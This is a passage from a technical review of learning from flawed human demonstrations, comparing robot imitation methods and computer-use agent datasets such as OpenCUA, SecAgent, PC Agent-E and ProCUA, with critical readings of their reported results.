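The straight-line assumption also limits where the method applies. In a block-stacking task, the researchers used the scores only for the approach to the first block. Successful grasps rose from 32.9% to 66.2%, but the robot completed the whole task in only 7.5% of attempts, up from 1.5%. They acknowledge that choosing a noise angle is hard when the robot has to go around an obstacle. The best angles in their tests were between 20° and 60°, and at 10° the method penalized some good movements.

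A newer method, from *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), uses demonstrators' retries to train a model that estimates the value of each step, and then gives segments containing mistakes less weight in behavior cloning. If someone reaches for a cup, misses and reaches again, the second attempt suggests that the first was not what they intended. The method requires no assumption about straight lines, but it can't detect mistakes that the demonstrator never noticed.

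### Quality estimates from a few labels

People can often recognize good work without being able to define it, so in *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) start with demonstrations that someone has labeled good, okay or bad. They assume the signs of quality in these demonstrations will also appear in new ones, even those from people with a different style.

Their algorithm cuts each demonstration into short segments and labels each with the time it occurs, because the same movement may be appropriate early in a task but not later. A neural network learns to represent segments of similar quality by similar numbers. It also learns that some segments, such as the final moments of a successful task, look alike at every level of quality. A second network, trained on pairs of segments, learns to give higher scores to those from better demonstrations. For a new demonstration,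 the algorithm calculates the share of segments whose scores are typical of good demonstrations.

The main trial used robomimic's 300 demonstrations of placing a square nut on a rod. Half had labels, and the algorithm had to choose 50 from the other half. When the same six operators had recorded both halves, 43 of the 50 were good demonstrations. A policy trained on the chosen 50 and the 50 best labeled demonstrations succeeded in 66% of attempts, the same as with a perfect choice, compared with 44% for a random choice.

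That result may overstate how well the algorithm recognizes quality. Robomimic's labels describe the operator, so every demonstration by a "better" operator counts as good. The algorithm could therefore have succeeded by recognizing people's styles. A second test rules this out by using different operators in the two halves:

| How the 50 demonstrations were chosen | Number labeled good | Success rate |
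|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 | 20% |
| By quality scores alone, without the learned representation | 27 | 38% |
| By Learning to Discern | 39 | 44% |
| By the true labels | 50 | 46% |

With only three operators in each half, it is hard to know how well this would work for a larger group. The researchers also did not train a policy on all the unlabeled demonstrations, so it is unclear whether selecting some of them worked better than using them all.

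The method scores individual segments but discards whole demonstrations, which Kuhar and colleagues list as a limitation. One could instead use the scores as weights during training, as CIQL does with its own scores.

### Learning a goal and exceeding the demonstrator

A person can know what a good table-tennis stroke looks like without being able to play one. A robot that learned the goal instead of copying the movements might therefore outperform its teacher. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that goal from demonstrations, in the form of a reward function that scores behavior. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy by trial and error to maximize that reward.

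*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) builds on two earlier methods, T-REX and D-REX. In T-REX, people rank demonstrations, and the method learns a reward function that gives higher totals to the higher-ranked ones. Ranking takes time, and people can make mistakes when the movements are similar. D-REX avoids this by producing its own ranking. It trains a policy to clone the demonstrations, replaces a share η of the policy's actions with random ones, and ranks attempts with more random actions lower, on the assumption that they are worse.

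Both methods learn from pairs of attempts, using the following probability that attempt i is better than attempt j:

P(i better than j) = exp(R_i) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

R is the total reward for an attempt. Chen and colleagues show that this formula discards information about how much noise each attempt contains. With three attempts at noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, training places the middle attempt's reward exactly halfway between the other two. It does the same at 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise may barely affect performance.

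Their own method, SSRR, assumes that performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases. In tests with trained agents on ten simulated tasks, such curves fitted the true results almost perfectly. The method has four steps:

1. Learn a rough reward function and a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Add different amounts of noise to the policy and score its attempts with the rough reward function.
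3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the relationship between noise and score.
4. Learn a new reward function whose totals match the curve, then train a policy to maximize it.

The researchers also add noise during the first step, so that the rough reward function learns to judge clumsy behavior. The table gives the true reward earned by three simulated robots that had to move forward:

| Robot | Number of demonstrations | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
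|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

A policy trained with Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) earned roughly three times as much reward as the demonstrations. However, the researchers learned five reward functions with each method and trained the final policy on the one that best matched the true reward, a choice that isn't possible when the true reward is unknown.

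The researchers also guided a real robot arm through five deliberately weak topspin strokes. The trained robot returned the ball 32% faster on average, and they reported 40% more topspin. This comparison includes only the robot's successful strokes, and about a quarter of its attempts failed.

Adding noise produces behavior worse than the demonstrations, but it doesn't show which parts of the demonstrations were already wrong. Suppose a player always holds the paddle too low. Random movements move the paddle out of that position and also spoil the stroke, so the reward function may treat the low position as part of good play. Reinforcement learning could then exaggerate the error instead of correcting it.

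### Behavior the demonstrator would accept

People often stop trying to improve a result once it is good enough. Someone who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be satisfied even if the landing was slow and jerky. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) assume that each demonstration met its demonstrator's own standard, which may vary between people and change with fatigue or practice. They look for a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrations on every measure in a list, such as distance from the landing pad and tilt, without trying to learn the standards themselves.

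For each demonstration, the algorithm adds up how far the policy is from beating it by a margin:

shortfall = Σ max(0, α_k (f_k(policy) − f_k(demonstration)) + 1)

Here f_k is the k-th cost, and α_k determines the size of the margin. Suppose every α_k is 1 and the policy has a distance cost of 2 and a tilt cost of 3. Against a demonstration with costs of 4 and 2, the policy's shortfall is 0 for distance and 2 for tilt. Against a clumsy demonstration with costs of 8 and 6, the shortfall is 0 for both. Clumsy demonstrations therefore stop influencing the policy once it beats them by the margin on every cost, and nobody has to label them.

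The policy attempts the task, the algorithm calculates how far it falls short of each demonstration, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to reduce these shortfalls. Another version compares segments, so it can learn from a good segment of a poor demonstration. If the shortfall for a demonstration reaches zero, its demonstrator should accept the policy's behavior no matter how they weigh the costs, provided that the list of costs covers everything they care about.

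Shah and colleagues tested how much the satisficing method depends on good demonstrations. For each of five simulated tasks, they trained on the best or worst 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of 100 demonstrations from an imperfect program, so the hardest version left out the best 40. On the pole-balancing task, both the satisficing method and T-REX still outperformed the best demonstrations they had trained on. T-REX was particularly strong on one of the other tasks, and the satisficing method generally held up better on the remaining three.

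The test with people used recordings of non-expert players landing a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. The results are average scores in the game:

| Behavior | Score |
|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 173 |
| Satisficing, whole demonstrations | 193 |
| Satisficing, segments (two versions) | 6 and −76 |
| Satisficing, with learned costs | −487 |
| Behavior cloning | −75 |
| T-REX (two versions) | −310 and −569 |

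The best version did much better than behavior cloning, but its lead over the players was small compared with the variation in their scores (a standard deviation of 118). The other versions did much worse than the players, so the approach is less reliable than its best result suggests.

The results depend heavily on which costs are listed. With the program's landing demonstrations, the version with learned costs beat demonstrations on all the original costs more than twice as often as a randomly chosen demonstration did. But its average score was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations. Early crashes may explain this, because costs add up over time and a crash stops them from growing. In an example from Shah and colleagues, each step costs 10. A demonstration that reaches the goal has a total cost of 40, a slower success costs 60, and a failure that ends early costs 30, the lowest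 of the three.

A high score doesn't guarantee acceptable behavior either. T-REX learned to balance the pole almost perfectly, but it moved the cart much more than the demonstrators had, which they would not have wanted if they cared about keeping the cart still.

### When a detour could be a mistake or a preference

Suppose several operators use a robot to move a cup to a tray 60 centimeters away. They all swing 20 centimeters to the right, although nothing blocks the direct path. They may want to keep the cup away from a laptop on the left, or they may have learned the task when a box stood in the way and kept the habit after the box was gone.

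Apart from random scatter, the recorded sideways position at the middle of the path is a* + b, where a* is the position the operators want and b is an error they share. If the detour is a preference, a* is 20 and b is 0. If it is a habit that no longer serves a purpose, a* is 0 and b is 20. Both cases produce the same recordings, so more demonstrations make the estimate of the sum more precise but don't show how much of it is error.

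Each method bases the division on its own assumption. For CIQL, if the cup moves in a straight line to its rightmost point and then straight to the tray, the angle between its direction and the direct line to the tray grows from 34° to 67° over the first half.

| Method | Assumption | Likely effect on the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-BC | Errors are smaller than the radius | Stays if the radius is small, but may shrink if it is large |
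| CIQL | People intend to move straight to the target | With a noise angle of 30°, the whole first half counts as an error; with 60°, most of it gets partial credit |
| Learning to Discern | Labels identify good work | Stays, because good and bad demonstrations all contain it |
| SSRR | Added noise makes behavior worse | Probably stays, because noise disrupts it |
| Satisficing | The list contains every cost that matters | Disappears if the list includes path length but not distance from the laptop |

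Both noise angles are within the range that worked best in Bu and colleagues' tests, so even a reasonable choice of angle can determine the answer without any evidence about what the operators wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behavior alone does not uniquely determine what they want and how they pursue it. Someone who always opens the left drawer may want what is inside and choose well, or want to avoid it and choose badly every time. Neither observing the person in more environments nor preferring simple explanations solves the problem. A preference for simplicity cannot rule out some explanations that would lead to very poor decisions.

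In practice, more observations can still help if we assume something about people's errors. If the operators stop making the detour when someone moves the laptop, the old box probably wasn't the reason for it. But they might have avoided the laptop because they wrongly believed the robot's motors could damage it. Ruling that out requires information from outside the recordings, such as the instructions the operators received or their answers to a direct question.

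Robots can also learn from people's corrections, but these contain errors too. In *Q-OIL* (2026), people's corrections were further from optimal than their ordinary demonstrations and did not consistently put the robot in a better position. People could not see the robot's whole policy, so they sometimes corrected the robot toward a different strategy.

The same ambiguity occurs in recordings of computer use. An employee who saves every report as a PDF before emailing it may want to prevent later changes, or may not know that the program can send the report directly. If the employee explained the reason when making the recording, an agent could learn whether to keep that step.

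## Trials of annotating and correcting recordings of computer use

Recordings of computer use seldom contain the person's reasons for each action, so several projects have a model write them afterwards. A model or an annotator can also look for wrong steps, which the project then deletes, corrects, or keeps but doesn't train on. The most detailed account of this work concerns AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 desktop tasks that Wang and colleagues collected for their OpenCUA agents.

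### How OpenCUA processes its recordings

AgentNet's 634 annotators were students, crowdworkers and employees of annotation companies, all working part-time. They chose their own tasks from about 200 popular applications and websites, because their knowledge of professional software varied. They had to write their goals in English, although about 86% of the uploads came from groups of native Chinese speakers, which may partly explain why some goals were vague. Reviewers graded each task on its clarity, variety and complexity rather than on whether every action was correct.

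A typical task produces thousands of raw events, which the processing reduces to an average of 18.6 steps:

1. Merge the raw events into actions. Successive turns of the mouse wheel, for example, become one scroll, and a mouse movement keeps only its start and end points.
2. Pair each action with a screenshot, which for clicks comes from before the mouse started moving.
3. Write the reasoning. A model called the generator receives the goal, the screenshots, the earlier steps and the action that the person took. A red marker and an enlarged image show it where the person clicked. It then writes the thoughts that could have led to the action.
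4. Check the step. A second model, the reflector, compares the screenshots before and after the action and checks that the action fits the written reasoning. If the step is wrong or redundant, the reflector flags it and explains why.
5. Rewrite the goal. A third model, the summarizer, replaces vague goals with precise ones that match the recording. It also scores the recording for efficiency, difficulty and how well it fits the goal.

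Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, plays all three roles. Using the model costs about $0.60 per task, compared with roughly $0.90 for the annotators' work.

In simplified form, training then minimizes

L(θ) = −Σ m_t log π_θ(r_t, a_t | s_t, h_t, g)

Here r_t is the written reasoning at step t, a_t the action, s_t the current screenshot, h_t the history of earlier steps and g the goal. The number m_t is 0 if the reflector flagged the step and 1 otherwise. A flagged action therefore adds nothing to the loss, but it stays in the history of later steps.

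Rewriting the goal after the fact is less risky than it may sound, because the new goal only has to describe what the person did. If someone meant to insert a table with five rows and inserted one with six, the recording is a poor example of the original goal but a good example of inserting a six-row table.

### The case for keeping mistakes

Wang and colleagues tolerate mistakes partly because fewer restrictions make it easier to collect many recordings. Their other argument, that agents need examples of recovery, resembles the reasoning behind DAgger and the experiments that disturb robots during demonstrations. Ordinary recordings already contain some of the examples that those methods create deliberately. If a person opens the wrong menu and closes it, the closing step shows the agent what to do on a screen that a flawless recording would not include.

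This works only if the reflector recognizes the wrong step and the person notices the mistake and repairs it. People's mistakes may also differ from an agent's. Few people click the same unresponsive button ten times, so recordings rarely show how to escape such a loop.

Tests of the trained agents are consistent with this. In one attempt to install a browser extension from the desktop, an OpenCUA agent mistakenly opened the Chrome Web Store and clicked "Sign In". It then went back, reopened the menu and found the setting it needed. But in failed attempts, Wang and colleagues found agents that repeated ineffective actions, stopped too early or continued after finishing the task. Some inserted text one character away from the right place and judged the result correct. The agents may recover more easily from a mistake that opens an obviously wrong page than from one that changes a small detail.

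### What the OpenCUA comparisons isolate

Wang and colleagues report three comparisons on OSWorld that bear on the value of annotation:

| Training data compared | Success rates | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only, or the full OpenCUA method | 4.4%, 18.5% | Reasoning, history format and additional training data |
| Short reasoning, or longer reasoning that reflects on errors | 11.5%, 15.3% | Length and content of the reasoning, and possibly the removal of flagged steps |
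| One reasoning format, or a mixture of three | 13.1%, 18.5% | Format only |

The agent in the first row trained on about 27,000 recordings and had a success rate of 4.4%, so a large set of recordings can be of little use without further processing. The full method did much better with about as many recordings, but it also gave the agent several screenshots at a time and mixed in other material, such as general text. The gap of 14 percentage points is therefore not due to the written reasoning alone.

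The second row compares shorter and longer versions of model-written reasoning, using 17,000 recordings and the same starting model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The shorter version followed Aguvis, an earlier project, while the longer one added planning, memory and comments on previous mistakes. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the agent improved because it became better at correcting itself, but more detailed planning could have had the same effect. The reflector both supplies the comments on errors and removes flagged steps, so the result may combine the effects of both.

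The 3.8-point difference is about 14 tasks. Wang and colleagues ran another finished agent, OpenCUA-7B, three times with a limit of 15 steps, and its success rate ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. Part of the difference could therefore be due to chance.

The third comparison is the best controlled, because both agents trained on the same recordings for the same number of steps. One trained only on annotations in a medium format, which describes the next action and the thoughts behind it. The other also trained on a short format, which describes just the next action, in one sentence, and a long format, which includes the action, the thoughts and a description of the screen. The agent trained on all three formats scored 5.4 points higher.

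The agent trained on the mixture can also use any of the formats in testing. It completed 18.5% of tasks with the medium format, 17.6% with the long one and 16.9% with the short one. Even when it wrote only the next action, without reasoning first, it kept most of its advantage over the agent trained on one format. This suggests that much of the benefit of written reasoning arises during training.

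None of these comparisons isolates the effect of error handling. That would require training two agents with the same written reasoning, one with the flagged steps included in the loss and one with them excluded.

### One recording with an error at step four

Other projects treat wrong steps differently. Suppose a person has to remove the logo from slide 3 of a presentation and export the slides as a PDF. They open the file (step 1), select slide 3 (step 2) and right-click the logo (step 3), but then click "Duplicate" instead of "Delete" (step 4). They undo this (step 5), right-click the logo again (step 6), click "Delete" (step 7), click the export button (step 8), save the PDF (step 9) and take the action that ends the task (step 10).

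In *SpiritSight Agent*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to clean part of the phone dataset Android in the Wild. They removed the steps that GPT-4o judged unreasonable and kept the rest of each recording. In the example, if GPT-4o judged every step correctly, this would leave the same nine steps as OpenCUA. But the SpiritSight agent has less information about the error, because it sees only the current screenshot and a list of up to five earlier actions.

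In *SecAgent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked each recording of a phone task from the beginning. At the first wrong action, they supplied the right one, and the agent did not train on any later steps. If the fourth action were wrong and the annotator replaced it with a click on "Delete", the agent would train on only four examples, including the corrected click.

*UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, August 2026) describes a method that repairs recordings where possible. A model writes new reasoning but leaves the person's actions unchanged. A reviewing model checks that the person completed the task and that each action matches the visible change on the screen. A mistaken click on "Duplicate" does produce a second logo, so it would probably pass this check and remain a training example.

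*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) describes PC Agent-E, an agent trained on 312 human recordings. At every step, the researchers kept the person's action and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet propose nine alternatives. Suppose the person clicked "Duplicate" at one step and the model proposed "Delete" eight times out of nine. "Duplicate" would then make up only 10% of the examples for that step, and an agent trained on them that takes its most probable action would click "Delete".

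The table assumes that the checking models judge correctly, and it counts each step once even if the agent trains on it in several formats:

| Method | Action to imitate at step 4 | Other steps used | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behavior cloning | Duplicate | 1–3 and 5–10 | 10 |
| OpenCUA | None | 1–3 and 5–10, with the error in the history | 9 |
| SpiritSight | None | 1–3 and 5–10 | 9 |
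| SecAgent | Delete | 1–3 | 4 |
| UI-Mate | Duplicate, with a written reason | 1–3 and 5–10 | 10 |
| PC Agent-E | Duplicate once, plus nine proposals by the model | 1–3 and 5–10, each with nine proposals | 100 |

PC Agent-E's annotators could discard a recording they were unhappy with, and rule-based filters removed some faulty steps, so the mistake might never reach the training data. OpenCUA's reflector could also misjudge step 5. Duplicating the logo and undoing it leaves the slide unchanged, so the reflector might flag both steps as redundant and remove the only example of recovery.

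### What gets lost after the first error

People recorded part of SecAgent's data, and an agent trained on those recordings produced the rest by carrying out further tasks, making mistakes of its own. The combined recordings contained 192,666 steps. Annotators checked or corrected 121,265 of them, and the remaining 37% came after the first error in a recording.

This procedure resembles DAgger in that a person gives the correct action where the agent went wrong. But the person corrects the agent's first error, and all the steps before it are correct, so a flawless recording could contain the same screen. The agent never trains on the screens that follow a mistake, which DAgger is meant to cover.

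Cutting recordings short also makes the later parts of a task rarer in the data. In the presentation example, the agent would get no practice exporting the PDF or recognizing that the task is finished. Xie and colleagues had people carry out tasks the agent seldom completed, which should restore some of these endings.

On the SecAgent project's own benchmark, the trained agent chose an acceptable action in 96.4% of steps and got every step right in 80.0% of tasks. The tests were offline, so the agent always saw the next recorded screen, even after a wrong choice. They didn't measure whether the agent could recover from its own mistakes, so any harm from discarding the later steps remains unknown.

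### What a judge removes by mistake

SpiritSight used GPT-4o to clean its data, which reduced 1.48 million steps to about 640,000. Two annotators then checked 100 of the kept steps and 100 of the removed ones. They agreed with GPT-4o on 93.7% of the kept steps and 76.3% of the removed ones. If these samples are representative, the cleaned data still contains about 40,000 bad steps, and GPT-4o removed about 200,000 good ones.

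These figures also imply that about 46% of the original steps were bad. Chai and colleagues' annotators rejected far fewer of the recorded actions in the same dataset (6.6% in one group and 18.7% in another), partly because they had first removed repeated and useless screenshots. The annotators who checked GPT-4o's work could see its verdicts, so they may have agreed with it too readily.

Huang and colleagues compared agents trained on the original steps, the cleaned steps, and the cleaned steps with written reasoning. On web tasks from Mind2Web, adding reasoning clearly helped, but cleaning the steps made relatively little difference. They suggest that large models tolerate errors during this early stage of training. But the phone recordings made up only about 11% of the training examples, and the agents later trained on Mind2Web's own demonstrations, which may have hidden an effect of cleaning.

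The cleaned data was also less than half as large. Removing errors may have helped while losing 200,000 good steps did harm, leaving little overall change. Training a third agent on a random sample of the original data, equal in size to the cleaned data, would have tested this.

### Reasons written after the fact

A model that writes reasoning for a recording has already been shown which action the person took. The prompt used by He and colleagues gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet the task, the earlier steps, the chosen action and a screenshot with red marks where the person clicked. It instructs the model to recreate the thoughts behind the action as if it were deciding at that moment, without using hindsight or mentioning the marks.

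At step 4 of the presentation example, the model would have to explain a mistaken click, and it might write that copying the logo before deleting it is a sensible precaution. Other recordings can outweigh an isolated error, but an agent trained on the explanation also learns a plausible argument for making copies, which it may apply in other programs. The reasoning at step 5 could still identify the mistake, because the prompt asks the model to consider whether the previous action was a misclick.

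OpenCUA reduces the risk by having a second model look at the result of each action. GPT-4o writes SecAgent's reasoning, but only after an annotator has confirmed or corrected the action. *UI-Mate* describes checks that reject reasoning if it contradicts the action or contains information the agent would not have. These checks can miss a fluent justification of a wrong click, because it is consistent with the action.

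A model can also invent a reason for a correct action. Someone who remembers which of two folders holds an invoice will open the right one immediately. A model asked to explain the click may write that invoices usually belong in the folder on the left. The example then appears to show a sound inference, although nothing on the screen supported it. The imitation gap remains, but the explanation makes it harder to notice. Annotators could prevent some of these errors by confirming or correcting the explanation when they submit a recording.

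Another risk is that the explanation draws on later screens. SpiritSight gave GPT-4o the screens from before and after each action and had it use the difference to describe the action's effect. Such descriptions can teach an agent what a button is for. But if a description mentions something that appears only on the second screen, the agent learns to state facts that aren't yet available to it.

Screenshots cause a similar problem. The UI-Mate team found that an image taken before a click can still reveal the target, because a button changes appearance when the mouse is over it. In that case, their method looks for an earlier frame, and if the screen was still loading, it looks for a later one. It deletes a recording only if such damage can't be repaired or the recording tool itself appears in the data.

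SecAgent's tests suggest that some annotations help mainly by supplying missing information. GPT-4o had written two kinds of text for each step, a summary of what had happened so far and the thoughts behind the next action. The researchers trained agents without one or the other, and also replaced the summary with more screenshots:

| What the agent used | Correct steps | Tasks with every step correct |
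|---|---|---|
| Summary, thoughts and one earlier screenshot | 94.8% | 72.8% |
| No thoughts | 94.0% | 68.9% |
| No summary | 90.6% | 56.4% |
| No summary, but five earlier screenshots | 95.0% | 73.0% |

The summary mattered much more than the thoughts, and five earlier screenshots with their actions were an adequate substitute for it. The summary therefore seems to help because it gives the agent information about what happened earlier, rather than because of the model's skill at reasoning. However, five screenshots require about 60% more input than one screenshot and a summary.

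### Whether the gains come from the people or the model

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet explains a person's action, its explanation also conveys some of its own knowledge of software. An agent that trains on such explanations may improve even if the recordings are no cleaner than before. PC Agent-E offers the best evidence on this because He and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on several combinations of human and model data. They tested it on 141 Windows tasks:

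| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human recordings with model-written reasoning | 17.2% |
| 3,120 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet doing the same tasks | 26.2% |
| 312 human recordings and 2,808 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.9% |
| 312 human recordings with nine alternatives per step | 36.0% |

The 141% relative gain that He and colleagues report is an increase from 14.9% to 36.0%, or 21.1 percentage points. The human recordings, with reasoning added by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, account for 2.3 of these points, or about three tasks. The remaining 18.8 points came when He and colleagues added the model's alternative actions. The human recordings were the same before and after that addition, so the larger gain is not evidence that cleaner human data improves an agent.

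The people still contributed something that the model did not. Training on the model's alternatives to human steps gave results 9.8 points higher than training on the model's own complete attempts. He and colleagues attribute the difference to each alternative starting from a screen that a competent person reached, whereas one mistake in the model's own attempts can spoil all the later steps. This reverses the roles in DAgger, because the person determines which situations appear in the data and the model proposes the actions.

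The difference corresponds to about 14 tasks, or 1.8 times its standard error, so it could be partly due to chance. The comparison may also have favored the human recordings, because annotators could discard a failed recording or change the task description to fit what they had done. The researchers apparently used all of the model's attempts, including failures. Removing those failures first would have made the test fairer.

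Nobody carried out the alternative actions to see whether they worked, so the method is fast. Producing them took about three hours, compared with 900 hours for the model's complete attempts. But if the model misunderstands a program, all nine alternatives may contain the same mistake and outnumber the person's correct action. The added data would then introduce a systematic error into a clean recording.

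The trained agent slightly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, which completed 32.6% of the tasks. He et al. examined 50 attempts in which the trained agent succeeded and the original model failed, and found that the agent planned better, wrote longer thoughts and checked its work more. It did not seem to know more about the software or click more accurately. A smaller model with 7 billion parameters, trained on the same data, improved only from 5.0% to 6.4%, probably because it lacked that knowledge and accuracy.

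The recordings also limited the agent. More than 90% of them had 15 steps or fewer, and when He and colleagues raised the agent's step limit from 30 to 50, its success rate fell from 36.0% to 31.4%. It often failed to notice that it had finished and then undid its own work. On OSWorld, it completed 10.9% of the feasible tasks, compared with 4.4% for the original model, but correctly declared only 63.3% of the impossible ones infeasible, compared with 86.7%. The original model probably did better on impossible tasks because it gave up easily, and recordings of people who succeed contain few examples of when giving up is right.

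The two contributions are harder to separate in the other projects. OpenCUA's reasoning came from the same Claude model, and each of its comparisons either used that reasoning in both versions or changed several things at once. UI-Mate's larger agent completed 77.0% of OSWorld-Verified tasks, compared with 52.5% for the model it started from. But its training also included successful attempts by other agents and a long period of trial and error, so the repaired human recordings may have contributed a lot or very little.

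UI-Mate can also use a recording without training on it. A model divides the recording into subtasks, each with a description of what the screen should show at the end. The agent receives this plan while it works and follows it only where it fits the current screen. The agent was trained on some plans that did not match the screen, so it should be able to skip a demonstrator's mistake. But a personal habit, such as saving a PDF first, would remain in the plan. In a test on 33 office tasks, giving the agent one recording of the same task raised the share it completed in full from 17.2% to 35.4%. Those recordings were successful attempts by a stronger agent, so it is unclear how well the method would handle human mistakes.

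## Reports from large training projects: when more human data helps and when it hurts

Training on AgentNet, the collection of desktop recordings behind OpenCUA, helped one team's agent and hurt another's. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, adding recordings raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld from 9.8% to 18.5%. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* that training an existing agent, UI-TARS 7B, on AgentNet lowered its success rate from 26.3% to between 8% and 10%. Such a fall after training on additional data is called negative transfer. UI-TARS 7B reached 45.0% after training on ProCUA, a dataset that the same researchers had a model generate without human demonstrators.

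Jung and colleagues attribute the fall to AgentNet's narrow tasks, its lack of complex tasks that span several applications, and its annotators' errors. But the two teams' experiments differed in many other ways, and neither team isolated the effect of errors.

### Two experiments with AgentNet

| | Wang and colleagues, AgentNet | Jung and colleagues, AgentNet | Jung and colleagues, ProCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
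| Starting model | Qwen2-VL-7B, a general model | UI-TARS 7B, a computer-use agent | UI-TARS 7B |
| Recordings | 7,000 to 27,000 | 22,500 | 93,000 |
| Recordings made on Linux | 7,000 to 10,000 | About 5,000 | 93,000 |
| Source of written reasoning | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not described | Kimi-K2.5 |
| Training steps | 3,400 for the largest set | 750 | About 4,800 |
| Success on OSWorld after training | 9.8% to 18.5% | 8% to 10% | 45.0% |

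OSWorld's test tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Moonshot AI, which recorded AgentNet's Ubuntu tasks, released only 5,000 of those recordings to the public. Jung and colleagues therefore had fewer Ubuntu examples than Wang and colleagues did.

Wang and colleagues started with 7,000 Ubuntu recordings and added 14,000 from Windows and macOS. They conclude that recordings from other operating systems help rather than cause negative transfer. However, the set that reached 18.5% also contained 3,000 more Ubuntu recordings, which probably account for part of the gain.

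They also varied each source separately and averaged the results over three benchmarks. Going from 3,000 to 14,000 Windows and macOS recordings raised the average score by 125% in relative terms, and going from 3,000 to 10,000 Ubuntu recordings raised it by 72%. If every doubling of a source raised the score by the same percentage, the gain per doubling was about 44% for Windows and macOS and 37% for Ubuntu, so the two sources were similarly useful overall. One of the benchmarks consists of AgentNet tasks kept out of training, so it favors an agent that has learned the annotators' habits.

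### The starting model matters

After training on AgentNet, Jung and colleagues' agent performed about as well as Wang and colleagues' agent did after training on 7,000 recordings. That was a decline for Jung and colleagues' agent and an improvement for Wang and colleagues' because the starting models were so different. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a newer and much larger relative of Wang and colleagues' starting model, completed only 4.4% of OSWorld-Verified tasks within 15 steps. A model at that level can't get much worse, whereas UI-TARS, Jung and colleagues' starting model, could already complete a quarter of the tasks.

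A small drop in per-step accuracy can cause a large drop in task success. On a 20-step task where any error causes failure, an agent that gets 93.5% of steps right would succeed 26.3% of the time. Lowering its per-step accuracy by about four percentage points, to 89.1%, would cut its success rate to 10%.

Part of the fall may have happened because training on unfamiliar data can at first disrupt what an agent has learned, whether or not humans produced the data. The agent's first recorded score during training on ProCUA was 11.7%, less than half of what UI-TARS had scored before, and it then climbed for thousands of steps. The AgentNet run ended after 750 steps, when the agent had seen each recording once, so it may have stopped before the score could recover.

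Training length doesn't explain the whole 35-point difference, though. In a separate test, Jung and colleagues trained the agent on ProCUA for only about 700 steps, and it scored 27.3%, 17 points above the best AgentNet result. That lead is about half of the final difference, and the other half came with more data and longer training.

OpenCUA-7B is the best evidence that training on human recordings does not limit a small agent to a 10% success rate. Wang and colleagues trained this agent, which is about the same size as UI-TARS 7B, on 38,000 human recordings mixed with general text and images. It completed about 27% of OSWorld-Verified tasks within 100 steps. But other teams can't fully repeat the experiment, because most of the 20,000 recordings from Ubuntu are not public.

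### How ProCUA replaces the demonstrator

One model, Kimi-K2.5, does all the work that AgentNet divided among annotators and reviewers:

1. The pipeline starts a Linux desktop and fills it with files, such as real spreadsheets from online forums or presentations from a research archive.
2. The model looks at the screen and the list of files and writes a goal. It also writes yes-or-no conditions that must hold for the goal to be possible, such as whether a certain file exists.
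3. With a different prompt, the model checks each condition. If one fails, it writes a new goal, taking the failed check into account.
4. The model carries out the task, writing its reasoning before each action, and declares success or failure at the end.
5. Each step becomes a training example with the three latest screenshots and a text summary of earlier steps.

This procedure should reduce intent mismatch, because the same model sets and pursues the goal. Jung and colleagues say that checking conditions was critical to their results, but they used it for only part of the data and did not compare agents trained with and without it.

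Human annotators still influenced what the synthetic tasks look like, because in step 2 the model receives an instruction from AgentNet as an example of style. Kimi-K2.5 may also have learned from recordings similar to AgentNet's, since its developer, Moonshot AI, recorded the Ubuntu tasks in that dataset.

### Testing the three explanations

Jung and colleagues describe most AgentNet recordings as single-application tasks with a median of 17 steps. ProCUA is fairly similar. Of the 34,854 ProCUA trajectories they analyzed, 73.9% used a single application, and the median in a sample of 5,000 was 19 actions. But ProCUA averages about 30 steps, compared with 19 for AgentNet, because some of its trajectories are very long.

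A lack of tasks that span several applications in AgentNet is also a doubtful explanation. Wang and colleagues used a model to classify AgentNet's tasks, and it classified 30.6% as requiring several applications or websites, slightly more than the 26.1% of ProCUA trajectories that used several applications. The definitions differ, since the AgentNet figure includes tasks that use two websites in one browser. The ProCUA figure also depends on the method of counting, since another analysis in the ProCUA report gives a median of two applications per trajectory. ProCUA's tasks may still require more reasoning, because many involve large spreadsheets that an annotator would be unlikely to have on a personal computer.

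In one direct test of variety, an agent trained on an even mix of application combinations scored 30.9% at about 700 training steps, compared with 27.3% for one trained on trajectories chosen without regard to variety. The difference is about 13 tasks, similar to the spread between repeated runs of OpenCUA-7B. Balancing the types of action instead lowered the score to 24.9%. Variety may help, but these effects are small compared with the 17-point gap between the datasets.

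The third explanation, annotation noise, remains untested. Jung and colleagues attribute it to crowdsourcing, but few of AgentNet's recordings came from a crowdwork platform. These are the accepted uploads before final verification:

| Source | Annotators | Recordings | Recordings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, a crowdwork platform | 294 | 1,218 | 4 |
| Students at other universities | 135 | 5,168 | 38 |
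| Students on the project's own team | 38 | 4,943 | 130 |
| Four annotation companies | 167 | 12,766 | 76 |

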